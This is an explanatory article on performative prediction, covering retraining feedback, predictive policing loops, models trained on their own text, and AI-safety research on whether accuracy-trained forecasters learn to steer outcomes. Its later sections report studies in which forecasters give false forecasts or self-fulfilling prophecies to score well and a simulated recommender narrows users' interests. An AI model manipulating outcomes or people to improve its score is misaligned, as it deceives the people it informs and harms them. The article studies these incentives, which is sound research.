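Chan considers two ways a forecast might change that chance. In the "drift" model, the chance moves part of the way toward the forecast. If it starts at 60% and moves halfway, a forecast of p changes it to R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. If the newspaper is graded only by squared error, its best report is 100%. Adding an expected fine equal to the square of the difference between its report and 60% lowers the best report to 65%. If the fine is ten times as large, the best report is 60.5%.

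No fine of this kind brings the report to exactly 60%. The benefit of a departure is proportional to its size, while the expected fine is proportional to its square, so the benefit exceeds the fine when the departure is small enough. Chan proves that this happens under every strictly proper scoring rule, however large the fine, unless the original chance is 0%, 50% or 100%.

In the "reversion" model, a confident forecast pulls the chance toward 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because victory looks certain. "Honest" also needs a careful definition here. Suppose the original chance is 80%. By Chan's standard, 80% is the honest report, but publishing it lowers the chance to 69%, so anyone who relied on it would be off by 11 percentage points. The self-consistent forecast, which matches the chance after publication, is about 73%. Without audits, the report with the lowest expected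 squared error is about 68%, after which the chance is 76%. Chan acknowledges that it's unclear what should count as manipulation when any report will change the chance.

Chan's solution is to pay the expert a fixed amount and keep the audits. The outcome then has no effect on the expert's pay, and the expert can do better only by reporting the original chance to avoid the fine. This might work for a salaried analyst, but it is harder to apply to an algorithm because nobody has explained how to fine one. The audit also requires someone to know how far a report is from the original chance, and clients often hire the expert to find out that chance in the first place. A fixed payment also gives the expert no reward for learning more about the event.

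### Forecasts for each possible response

A client could instead ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. For example, a *conditional forecast* of traffic might give the chance of delays if most drivers take Route A and the chance if most take Route B. Publishing the forecast may change which route drivers choose, but it needn't change the chance of delays given their choice.

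A forecaster rewarded for accuracy can still get a good score after giving a false forecast. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict and falsely forecasts a terrible jam there. The drivers all take Route B, where the forecaster makes an accurate prediction and gets a good score. Nobody discovers that the forecast for Route A was false, because nobody drove on it.

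Boeken and colleagues prove that if there is no restriction on how people react to forecasts, ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honest forecasts even for the response people choose. For instance, if drivers took the predictable route only when its forecast was slightly wrong, a forecaster who wanted a good score would have to make that forecast slightly wrong. The theorem allows for any reaction, however peculiar, so it doesn't imply that most real audiences create this incentive. Redesigned rewards can avoid the problem in some settings, for example by not giving the forecaster credit for making the event easier to predict.

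These incentives all apply to a forecaster who compares the scores different forecasts would earn, taking into account how each would change the event. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this with a forecaster who takes the event's current probability as given, matches the forecast to it, and repeats this when the probability changes. That process can settle only on a self-consistent forecast, because the forecaster would still have a reason to revise any other. Repeatedly retraining a model on new outcomes works roughly this way.

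## What happens when a model is retrained on outcomes it helped to cause?

When a model's forecasts become less accurate, its owners usually retrain it on newer outcomes. If the old forecasts influenced those outcomes, retraining changes the forecasts, and the new forecasts influence the outcomes used in the next round of training.

In the election example, donors and volunteers flock to the likely winner, so a forecast of p gives her a chance of R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. Suppose a website covers hundreds of similar races and publishes the same chance of winning for every front-runner. After each round of elections, it replaces that number with the share of front-runners who won. It starts at 50%, and 55% of them win. It publishes 55% the next time, and 57.5% win. Later forecasts are 57.5%, 58.75% and so on, halving the distance to 60% each time. Retraining never leads to 100%, although that forecast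 would have a lower expected squared error than 60%.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this process its standard mathematical form in the original *Performative Prediction* paper. They replace the fixed population D of ordinary theory with D(θ), the population that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. This *distribution map* covers inputs as well as outcomes, so it can describe applicants who change their finances to please a bank's model. A model's error on the data it produces is its *performative risk*:

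PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the forecasts and the cases used to grade them.

Under the map, the data depend only on the current model, so deploying the same model always produces the same data. In real populations, earlier models also affect the data. A borrower who defaulted because of last year's interest rate still has the default on her record after the bank changes its model.

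### Stable models and optimal models

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower error on the data that the first model's deployment produces, so retraining it returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own deployment would produce. For the election website, a forecast of 60% is stable and a forecast of 100% is optimal.

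The stable and optimal models differ even when forecasts have a weaker effect. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, but two groups of borrowers work equally well. Suppose one group has a 60% chance of repaying and the other 40%, and a forecast raises or lowers a borrower's chance by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%. The stable forecasts are 62.5% and 37.5%, which match the actual chances. The optimal forecasts are 66.7% and 33.3%, although the actual chances would then be 63.3% and 36.7%. This exaggeration reduces the expected error only slightly, from 0.2344 to 0.2333. In this example, the two models are the same only if forecasts have no influence.

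### When does retraining settle down?

Retraining can settle on one forecast, alternate forever, or end up somewhere that depends on where it started. The table applies the website's procedure to three response functions from earlier examples:

| Response to the forecast | Successive forecasts | Where they end |
|---|---|---|
| R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p | 50%, 55%, 57.5%, 58.75%, … | 60% |
| R(p) = 1 − p | 30%, 70%, 30%, 70%, … | Nowhere |
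| The bank run, starting at 50% | 50%, 47.6%, 44.6%, 41.0%, … | 10% |
| The bank run, starting at 70% | 70%, 71.8%, 73.8%, 75.9%, … | 90% |

In the second row, retraining never reaches the self-consistent forecast of 50%. In the bank example, the first guess determines whether the newspaper ends up forecasting calm or panic, and either forecast will look correct.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a theorem about when retraining converges. It uses three constants:

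- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data to the model. If the parameters change by some amount, the data change by at most ε times as much. The change in the data is the least amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it has to move. For a single yes-or-no event, this is just the change in the event's chance, so ε is the steepest slope of the response function.
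- γ measures how sharply the loss curve bends upward. A loss with a positive γ is *strongly convex*, which means its curve is at least as steep-sided as some bowl.
- β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or parameters change. A loss with such a limit is *smooth*.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and after k rounds of retraining

distance from the stable model ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × starting distance

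To see why, suppose the last retraining moved the parameters by one unit. The data then shift by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss at the old minimum by at most εβ. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, the new minimum is at most εβ/γ away from the old one. If that ratio is below one, each retraining moves the parameters by at most that fraction of the previous move, so they converge to a single point.

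For squared error on a single probability, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. In the election example ε is 0.5, so the distance to 60% halves with each retraining. When R(p) = 1 − p, ε is 1 and the guarantee no longer applies. In the bank example, the response function's slope is greater than 1 near 60%, so small departures from that forecast grow.

Retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. Without strong convexity, even a tiny influence on the outcome can prevent convergence. Suppose the penalty is absolute error, for which the best forecast is always 0% or 100%, and let R(p) = 0.51 − 0.02p. A forecast of 0% makes the chance 51%, so retraining switches the forecast to 100%. That makes the chance 49%, so retraining switches the forecast back to 0%. This cycle repeats forever, although the forecast never moves the event's chance by more than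 two percentage points. Retraining can also fail if the loss is strongly convex but not smooth.

Taking smaller steps sometimes helps. If the forecaster in the second row moved only halfway toward each new result, the forecast would go straight from 30% to 50% and stay there. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining by small steps also converges, though under a stricter limit on ε. Real data also introduce sampling error, and their guarantee for finite samples can require a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

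In strategic classification, where applicants alter their features to get a better forecast, ε measures how easily they can do so. Perdomo and colleagues subtract (x′ − x)²/2ε from an applicant's utility for changing a feature from x to x′. If the model adds θ to the risk score for each unit of the feature, the applicant's best choice is x′ = x − εθ. When ε is large, a bank that keeps retraining may never reach a model that still fits its applicants after they respond to it.

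### Why the records can't reveal a better model

Suppose the election website has settled on 60%, and an analyst wonders whether 100% would be more accurate. In the records, 40% of front-runners lost, so a forecast of 100% has an average squared error of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the current forecast, and the analyst rejects it. But if the website had published 100%, 80% of front-runners would have won and the error would have been 0.20.

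Collecting more records at 60% wouldn't help, because the records would look the same if forecasts had no influence and every front-runner had a 60% chance. In that case, a forecast of 100% really would have an error of 0.40. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

The missing information is the effect of changing the forecast. Let φ be the current model and θ a possible replacement. Adding and subtracting the replacement's error on the existing data gives

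PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the replacement's error under current conditions, which a developer can measure from existing records. The bracketed term is the change in error caused by moving from the old population to the new one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the first term *learning* and reducing error through the second *steering*. For a switch from 60% to 100%, the sum is 0.40 + (0.20 − 0.40) = 0.20. The switch would increase error if the population stayed the same, but steering reduces error by more than that increase.

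Retraining minimizes only the first term, but it can change the second by accident. When the website raises its forecast from 50% to 55%, learning lowers the expected error from 0.25 to 0.2475. The extra donors then lower it to 0.245.

A developer can easily check whether a model is stable by retraining it and seeing whether the error falls. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking whether it is optimal means comparing it with every other model, each tested on the data it would itself produce. Nobody can do this from the records of one deployment.

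Trying small changes and keeping those that help doesn't always find the best forecast either. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, study conditions under which a developer can find the optimum, and note that performative risk can have flat points where the error is high. For example, if R(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, retraining always converges to 50%, where the expected squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Forecasts of 0% and 100% each have an error of 0.10. If R(p) = 0.12 + 0.8p, a developer who starts at 40% and keeps making small improvements will end at 0%, with an error of 0.12, even though a forecast of 100% would have an error of 0.08.

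In these examples, the forecast strongly influences the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when influence is weak and the loss is well behaved. For squared error on a single probability, the two forecasts are at most ε apart. If a ten-point change in the forecast never moves the chance by more than half a point, ε is 0.05 and the forecasts differ by at most five points.

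Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the optimal model typically more desirable because it has the lowest error. Lowest error is a questionable standard when much of the improvement comes from steering the outcome. In the election example, the stable forecast would inform readers better than the optimal one.

### Learning how people respond

The website's early records, unlike its later ones, can help show how its forecasts affect outcomes. When it raised its forecast from 50% to 55%, the share of front-runners who won rose from 55% to 57.5%. If nothing else changed between those elections, the slope of the response function is 0.5. But the website needs a record of its published forecasts to calculate this, and a better year for front-runners could have produced the same increase.

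Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when a developer can separate the effect of a forecast from other influences on the outcome. If a bank's model always gives the same forecast to borrowers with the same features, the bank never sees how a different forecast would have affected them. So the bank generally can't identify the effect of the forecasts from one such model's records, even if it has stored every forecast.

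They describe three situations in which a forecast's effect can be separated from the effects of borrowers' features. In the simplest, the forecasts include some randomness, so similar borrowers receive different ones. In the second, the model issues only a few distinct forecasts, such as "low risk" and "high risk". Borrowers just above and just below the boundary are nearly identical, so a sudden difference in their default rates probably comes from the forecast. In the third, the forecasts depend on borrowers' features in a more complicated way than the outcomes do, which leaves some variation in the forecasts that the features' own effects can't explain.

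Ignoring a forecast's effect on the outcome leads to errors when the developer changes models. Suppose that raising a website's estimate of a house's price by $10,000 raises the sale price by $1,000, and that a new model's estimates typically differ from the old ones by $50,000. By Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' formula, someone who learned to predict prices perfectly from sales under the old model would typically have an additional error of $5,000 under the new one. This additional error is proportional to both the strength of the influence and the difference between the models' estimates.

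### Predictive policing

The election website gets the result of every race, whatever it forecast. A police department learns much more about crime in the places it patrols than elsewhere. If the department uses a model's forecasts to decide where to patrol, the model influences which outcomes enter its own training data.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac looked for this problem in drug crime in Oakland, California. They combined a simulated population matching the city's demographics with a national health survey, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But in the police records for 2010, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

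Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a major vendor of policing software, for every day of 2011. The algorithm uses past crimes to forecast the next day's crime in each small square of the city, and the squares with the highest forecasts get extra patrols. Black residents would have received targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. In a second simulation, they increased the crimes observed in targeted squares by 20% and used the increased counts in later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and other squares grew wider than in the original simulation.

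Lum answered several objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. One was that PredPol uses crime reports instead of arrests. She replied that the Oakland data included reports that hadn't led to an arrest, and that reports can be biased too. Another was that people don't always use drugs where they live. She cited research suggesting that most drug use happens indoors, and noted that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use. Lum and Isaac had chosen drug crime, which PredPol didn't forecast, because the health survey offered an independent comparison.

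These are reasonable replies, but the feedback result depends on the 20%, which Lum and Isaac assumed rather than measured. They also left out the possibility that patrols deter crime, which would weaken the feedback. Their simulation shows how a loop could arise, but not that one occurred in Oakland.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback mathematically as draws from an urn. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in neighborhood A and black balls for those in B. Each day an officer draws a ball, returns it, and patrols the matching neighborhood. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn.

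When both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, and the starting balls determine how likely each value is. With one ball of each color at the start, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. So the department may conclude that A has 90% of the crime when it has half.

If the crime rates differ even slightly, one neighborhood eventually gets all the patrols. Suppose patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. When patrols are evenly split, B supplies about 52% of new records. When B gets 90% of the patrols, it supplies about 91%. B's share of new records is always slightly higher than its share of patrols, so its share of both keeps rising toward 100%.

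Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on the estimates of drug use, the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in the urn model it received 100%.

Residents report many crimes to the police, wherever officers are patrolling, so Ensign and colleagues also tested the effect of including these reports. When they gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the simulated patrols still settled on the wrong share, but the error was much smaller. Their equation gives the first area a share of about 60%, only three points too high. This calculation assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they don't. In simulations with the PredPol algorithm, results varied widely from run to run, and adding reported crimes didn't eliminate the problem.

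"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" proposes a simple correction, discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit. Suppose police spend 90 days in A and 10 in B, and find a crime on one visit in ten in each. They record nine crimes in A and one in B. Discarding 90% of the crimes from A and 10% of those from B leaves an average of 0.9 for each, correctly showing equal rates. In the simulations, this brought PredPol's forecasts close to the right ratio on average, although they remained noisy. The correction wouldn't help if police never visit a neighborhood, or if officers in one area record offenses that officers elsewhere ignore.

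Similar loops exist in deployed systems outside policing. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) describe a Mexican system for targeting social services, whose interventions change the households it later assesses, and a clinical system that predicts which HIV patients will stop attending appointments. The clinic's outreach affects those patients' later records, which are used to train the next model. De Unánue and Sobrino don't measure how far either model's forecasts drifted as a result.

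### Language models trained on their own text

People publish some of the text that language models generate, and a later model may train on it. A simple response function shows when this matters.

Suppose human writers use the word "crucial" 10 times in every 10,000 words, and half of the next model's training text comes from the current model. If the current model uses the word 20 times, the training text will contain it 15 times on average, and the next model will use it 15 times. The model after that will use it 12.5 times, and later ones will approach 10, because the human half of the text keeps reducing the error. If *all* the training text came from the previous model, the next model would use the word at the same rate as the previous one, whatever that rate was.

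The correction is weaker if the model's output differs systematically from what it learned. Suppose a developer makes the model a more enthusiastic assistant, and it uses "crucial" 10% more often than its training text did. If half the training text comes from models, the word's frequency settles at about 11 per 10,000. If nine-tenths does, it settles at 100 per 10,000, ten times the human rate. A small bias in each generation can therefore become very large when most of the training text comes from models.

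Rare words can also disappear by chance. A word that writers use once in every 10,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000. If the sample lacks the word, a model that copied the sample's frequencies would never write it, and a successor trained only on that model's text couldn't recover it. Real language models train on far more text and give every word some probability, so this example exaggerates the speed of the loss. It also assumes that people don't adopt the model's habits in their own writing. If they did, the correction from human writing would be even weaker.

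### Changing people and learning about them

Developers often try a model on a small group before using it on everyone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask how well the results carry over when the small group, the wider population, or both respond to the forecasts. In the worst case, the two respond in opposite ways. For instance, a navigation app might look accurate in a San Francisco trial because drivers there behave as it predicts, then fail in the rest of the Bay Area because drivers there do the reverse.

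Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on how much worse a model could do in the population than in the sample. Part of the limit comes from ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. Another part depends on the fraction of the sample that changes in response to forecasts, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it if that fraction stays the same. They conclude there is a trade-off between changing people and learning about them.

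They illustrate this with German employment records. An employment agency might forecast who will stay unemployed and offer job training to those at highest risk. If the training works, these people find jobs, and their records no longer show what would have happened to similar people without the training.

Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. Rodemann and colleagues calculated with 95% confidence that a model retrained on the changed records would have an average logarithmic penalty at most 0.3 higher in the original population than in those records. Sampling error accounted for only about 0.01 of this limit, and the changes accounted for the rest. A difference of 0.3 is large, equivalent to giving what happened a probability of 52% instead of 70%, but the actual difference could be much smaller.

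The data also didn't include any forecasts that an agency had used. Some people's circumstances would have changed within two weeks of losing a job even without a forecast, so the 1,816 changes don't show how many people a forecast affected. Rodemann and colleagues call the exercise a "mere illustration".

They simulated the training program for a second group of 41,585 people. They assigned between 1% and 50% of them to training, starting with those at highest predicted risk, and assumed that everyone trained found a job. The limit on the model's error rose as the program expanded, so a larger program would help more people but give the agency a weaker guarantee about its forecasts.

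This is consistent with the theorem on retraining. Perdomo and colleagues assume the developer collects new cases from the whole population after each deployment, whereas Rodemann and colleagues mainly consider a developer who keeps retraining on the same sample as it changes. In that case, they find that the original model, trained before anyone responded, has the strongest guarantee. The later samples are still useful for estimating how many people respond to forecasts. Rodemann and colleagues recommend using the original model for new people and the later samples to judge how large its errors might be.

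## Would an algorithm trained for accuracy learn to influence outcomes?

The election website did not use its influence over voters to reduce its error. Retraining moved its forecast to 60% and kept it there, although a forecast of 100% would have had a lower expected error. With a different training method or a more capable forecaster, the forecast might go past 60%.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised this worry in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 short story about a machine that answers questions about the future. The argument is that training favors whatever lowers a forecaster's error, including forecasts that lower it by changing the world, so a machine built to predict events will learn to bring about events that are easy to predict.

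Some forecasts can lower error by influencing the outcome, as the election example shows, though a rain forecast can't. The claim about training is harder to assess because error can be measured on existing races or on races that the new forecast could influence. On existing races for which the website published 60%, a forecast of 100% has a higher error than 60%. It has a lower error only if the website publishes it, because more front-runners then win. A training program that judges forecasts only on existing races will therefore never favor 100%.

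*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive to influence outcomes *present* if influencing them would improve the algorithm's performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the algorithm, given enough capacity and training, would learn to influence outcomes more often than chance, and *hidden* if it wouldn't. Demski's argument infers a revealed incentive from a present one, and whether that inference is valid depends on how the training works.

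### Which training methods reward influence?

Training on a fixed archive doesn't reward a model for influencing outcomes. If the archive contains a race from 2015, changing the model's forecast for that race can't change who won it. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, point out that a model trained on historical data may learn a lot about how the world works without learning to affect outcomes through its forecasts, since that would never have improved its score. The model could still learn that forecasts influence events, because the archive may include elections in which a published forecast kept voters at home. But training wouldn't have rewarded it for using that knowledge to influence events itself. The same applies to the first stage of training a language model, which uses existing text.

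It's less obvious what happens when a model trains on the outcomes of its own published forecasts, since those outcomes do depend on what it published. Suppose the election website adjusts its forecast slightly after each race, in proportion to the miss. At a forecast of 60%, each win pulls the forecast up by an amount proportional to 0.4, and each loss pulls it down by an amount proportional to 0.6. Since 60% of front-runners win, the upward pull averages 0.6 × 0.4 and the downward pull 0.4 × 0.6, so they cancel. If the website starts at 100% instead, wins have no effect and the 20% of front-runners who lose pull the forecast down. The updates lead away from the forecast with the best score:

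| Published forecast | Front-runners who win | Expected squared error | Average direction of the updates | Direction that would lower the expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.26 | Up | Up |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | None | Up |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 | Down | Up |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 | Down | None (already at the maximum) |

The last two columns differ because the expected error depends on the forecast in two ways. As the forecast p rises, the expected error changes at the rate

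2(p − R(p)) + R′(p)(1 − 2p)

The first term is the effect of learning, and the second is the effect of steering the outcome. Ordinary training computes the slope of the penalty after each race, when the outcome is already fixed at 0 or 1, so it measures only the first term.

Programmers call this a *stop-gradient*, after a command that makes software treat a quantity as constant when calculating slopes. Nobody has to use the command here, because the program cannot calculate how the forecast affected the race.

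With the second term missing, the updates can settle only where the first term is zero, which means p = R(p). Oesterheld and colleagues prove that they settle on such a self-consistent forecast if training starts close enough to it, the steps are small, and the event's chance doesn't respond too steeply to the forecast. For squared error on a single probability, the response is gradual enough if the slope of the response function at that forecast is between −1 and 1. In the bank-run example, the forecasts of 10% and 90% meet this condition, but 60% doesn't.

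Oesterheld and colleagues don't claim that this makes a trained forecaster safe. Training may fail to converge. Even if it rewards the right behavior on every training example, the model may behave differently on a new kind of question.

Reinforcement learning can reward influence because it favors forecasts that scored well, whatever the reason. Suppose the website publishes 60% for a random half of its races and 100% for the rest. The average errors will be about 0.24 and 0.20, so the program will shift toward 100%, even without any information about donors or volunteers. Oesterheld and colleagues mention two standard methods that would lead to the best-scoring forecast instead of the self-consistent one. *Policy gradients* adjust the probability of each forecast according to its score, as in the website example. *Q-learning* estimates the expected score of every available forecast and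 picks the one with the highest estimate.

An algorithm can learn to influence outcomes only if people see its forecasts before the events happen. When developers use reinforcement learning to train a language model on questions that have already been resolved, its forecasts can't change the outcomes, so training doesn't reward influence. Developers would create that incentive if they published the model's forecasts on open questions and trained it on the results. Learning this way would be very slow for elections, whereas a website that recommends videos can find out within seconds whether a visitor clicked, and can repeat the experiment millions of times a day.

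Selection among deployed models can also reward influence, even if each model learns by ordinary updates. A company might run 20 versions of the election website in different states and each year replace the worst-scoring versions with copies of the best. A version that happens to publish 100% will tend to outscore one that publishes 60%, and the company will copy it. An automated search for good training settings could have the same effect. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a search that ranks candidates by their total score over a period of use will select learning algorithms that exploit their influence.

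Influencing outcomes gives a model less of an advantage when competing models forecast the same events. Suppose a widely read website gives front-runners a 100% chance of winning, and as a result 80% of them win. Two obscure rivals forecast the same races. The website has an expected error of 0.20. A rival that forecasts 60% also has an error of 0.20, and one that forecasts 80% has an error of 0.16. The website has made the races more predictable, which has mostly helped its competitors. Selection in a tournament like Metaculus's, where every bot answers the same questions, should therefore favor bots that predict outcomes rather than influence them.

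### Does the forecaster need to model itself?

A forecaster might also take its own influence into account through reasoning, whether or not training rewarded this. John_Maxwell (2019) argues in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that this wouldn't happen by default. Maxwell, a blogger on the forum where Demski's story appeared, offered the prize to the first reader who could clearly explain how things might go wrong anyway.

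Maxwell's example is a stock analyst who thinks that Acme Corp is overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing this, she realizes that her column could make investors sell until Acme is no longer overvalued. She drops the column and looks for one that will still be true after people have read it. To do this, she has to imagine publishing each possible column and ask what would happen next. An ordinary predictive model doesn't take that step. It computes its output from its inputs, which can't include the output because it doesn't exist yet.

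The model's picture of the world might still include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic. Maxwell expects the model to treat this machine like any other object, because without special programming nothing identifies it as the model itself. If the model tried to simulate the machine in detail, the simulated machine would have to simulate another, and so on without end, so the model would probably crash or produce a rough approximation.

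In the comments on Maxwell's post, Evan Hubinger objected that training tends to favor simple models. He argued that a model that can make predictions and also stores a separate description of a machine making the same predictions holds the same information twice. Using one set of machinery for both would be simpler, and such a model would in effect have identified the machine as itself. Maxwell replied that a model can have machinery without recognizing it as its own, just as a program that compresses files has no special ability to compress its own code. Neither had an experiment to settle the matter.

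Lukas Finnveden's disagreement with Maxwell turned out to be about the training data. Maxwell had in mind an algorithm trained on a fixed archive, while Finnveden had in mind one that makes predictions in the real world and learns from what happens afterwards. Finnveden thought that an algorithm that learned by trial and error would learn to look for self-consistent forecasts. This isn't quite right for probability forecasts, since trial and error would lead the election website to forecast 100% rather than the self-consistent 60%.

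### Belief in a reliable predictor

Maxwell soon argued against his own position in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019). He considers a forecaster that represents the Predict-O-Matic only roughly, as something whose predictions always seem to come true. The forecaster works by drafting a story about the future and revising the parts that don't fit together.

The forecaster can find a self-consistent forecast without identifying the Predict-O-Matic as itself. In its first draft, the Predict-O-Matic announces a 30% chance of a bank run. The forecaster predicts that this would reassure readers and lower the true chance to about 25%. But then the Predict-O-Matic would have been wrong, which is implausible given its record. So the forecaster changes the announcement to 25%, predicts the new reaction, and continues until the announcement and the true chance agree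 at 10%.

The machine in the story can even be different from the one writing it. Suppose forecaster A is predicting what a president will do after consulting forecaster B, which has an excellent record. A might draft a million stories, each with B giving a different answer, and discard those in which B turns out to be wrong. In every remaining story, B's answer comes true once the president has acted on it. If A then publishes one, it may be choosing between very different futures based on small differences in plausibility.

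In reply to a reader, Maxwell conceded that this wouldn't always happen. Changing B's answer to fit the outcome might make the rest of the story less plausible, and fixing the rest might make B's answer wrong again. But a fully consistent story is among the most plausible, so a good search would tend to find it.

The prize went to a commenter called Bunthut, who described how a false belief about the machine could confirm itself. Suppose the forecaster believes that the metal box on your desk always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paper clips. You ask how likely your digital records are to survive for 100 years. That depends on how well you protect them, which depends on the box's answer. A low probability would lead you to rely on paper and buy more paper clips. So the forecaster predicts that the box will give the lowest probability that would prove accurate once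 you acted on it, and you receive that answer. It is correct, and the box has behaved as the forecaster believed it would, although nobody designed it to promote paper clips.

These thought experiments concern a program that revises whole stories until they are consistent. They show that removing a forecaster's knowledge of itself wouldn't rule out self-fulfilling forecasts, but they don't show that existing forecasting systems work this way.

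### Finding a self-consistent forecast by accident

A forecaster can reach a self-consistent forecast without searching for one. In an example Vanessa Kosoy gave in the discussion of Maxwell's first post, a forecaster names one of two outcomes, A or B. A happens 99% of the time if the forecaster names A, and B always happens if it names B. The forecaster assumes that its forecasts have no effect, so it estimates how often A happens and names A with that frequency.

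Suppose the forecaster starts by naming A half the time. A then happens only 49.5% of the time, so the forecaster lowers its estimate and names A slightly less often. If it based each new estimate on a fresh batch of outcomes, it would name A only about 18% of the time after 100 batches, and would eventually name B every time. It ends up with the more dependable of two self-fulfilling forecasts without ever comparing them.

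This can happen without any training. Maxwell's follow-up describes people who keep asking a Predict-O-Matic the same question. Each time, it has data on its last answer and how people responded, so it gives a different one. Eventually, that data gives it no reason to change its answer.

When there are several self-consistent forecasts, a forecaster that searches for them would behave differently from one that is retrained. In the bank example, the first forecast determines whether retraining leads to 10% or 90%. A program that solved p = R(p) would find 10%, 60% and 90%, and would need some rule for choosing among them. Treutlein and Hudson prefer a forecaster whose choice depends on its starting point, because it isn't choosing outcomes to suit a goal. That is a real advantage, but such a forecaster can still arrive at 90% by accident.

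Treutlein and Hudson also warn that even a forecaster with a stop-gradient may influence outcomes to find a forecast that stays correct. They consider it safest to ask the forecaster only about things it can't affect.

Demski doubted that the line between accident and search is always clear. He imagined someone who often asks the Predict-O-Matic what they will do next, and tends to do it if they can see how. The predictions make this person's behavior more regular, and the machine learns which predictions work best as suggestions. The learning algorithm doesn't search for self-fulfilling forecasts, but the interaction between the machine and the person gradually leads to them. A machine that could predict this process might immediately give the prediction it would end with.

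### Experiments with hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues tested several training methods on small artificial problems where a program could score better by influencing outcomes. In one, a program repeatedly predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. The program can therefore accept a larger error now to make the next prediction easier.

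Programs trained by ordinary gradient updates almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20% and randomly changes settings such as the size of the learning steps. The penalty for errors stayed the same, but with large populations the programs often learned to predict more than 0.5. This happened because selection between copies rewarded programs for making the next step easier, which the ordinary updates did not do.

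Another test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises its current reward by half a point and lowers its next reward by a full point. The designers wanted an agent that considers only its current reward and so has no reason to influence the future. Such an agent should always defect. Again, ordinary training produced the intended behavior, but population-based training often didn't. Failures were more common when the population was larger and when the method replaced the worst agents more often.

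One explanation is that selection takes place over a longer period than a single step. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing population-based training with a different outer method that rewarded the total over several steps. Agents then learned to cooperate only when the period was longer than one step, as this explanation predicts. But population-based training had produced cooperation even when it selected agents after every step, so the longer period could not be the only cause.

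The other explanation is that an agent's current and previous moves are correlated. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous move too, so it usually gets the higher reward that follows cooperation. An observer who compared agents after a single step would see the cooperators doing better and might copy them, even though each cooperator would have earned more on that step by defecting.

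Q-learning can make this mistake without any selection between agents. Krueger and colleagues set it to consider only the current reward. It chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest estimated reward. If each move had been equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, the algorithm would have learned that defecting earns half a point more. But because it usually repeated its last move, most of its rewards were either 0 for cooperating after cooperation or −0.5 for defecting after defection. In three of five runs, it continued to cooperate about 80–90% of the time.

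A forecaster could make the same mistake if its forecasts had a delayed effect. Suppose confident forecasts make next month's elections more predictable. If a website alternated between long periods of confident forecasts and long periods of cautious ones, its confident forecasts would score better, even if each one slightly worsened the score for its own month. An algorithm that recorded only each month's forecast and score could learn to favor confident forecasts.

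### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news website, which is closer to a real application. At each step, a user of some type arrives, and a small neural network predicts which kind of article the user will click. The website uses that prediction to choose the top article. Seeing the article increases the user's interest in its topic. Users of that type also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like what the website showed them.

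The network can become more accurate by learning what people like, but also if people's interests narrow or hard-to-predict users leave. Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with population-based training, which trained 20 networks and selected among them for accuracy every ten steps. They repeated the comparison 20 times, using the same random numbers for both methods each time.

Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users more quickly. Within a few hundred steps, the website typically had only one type of user left.

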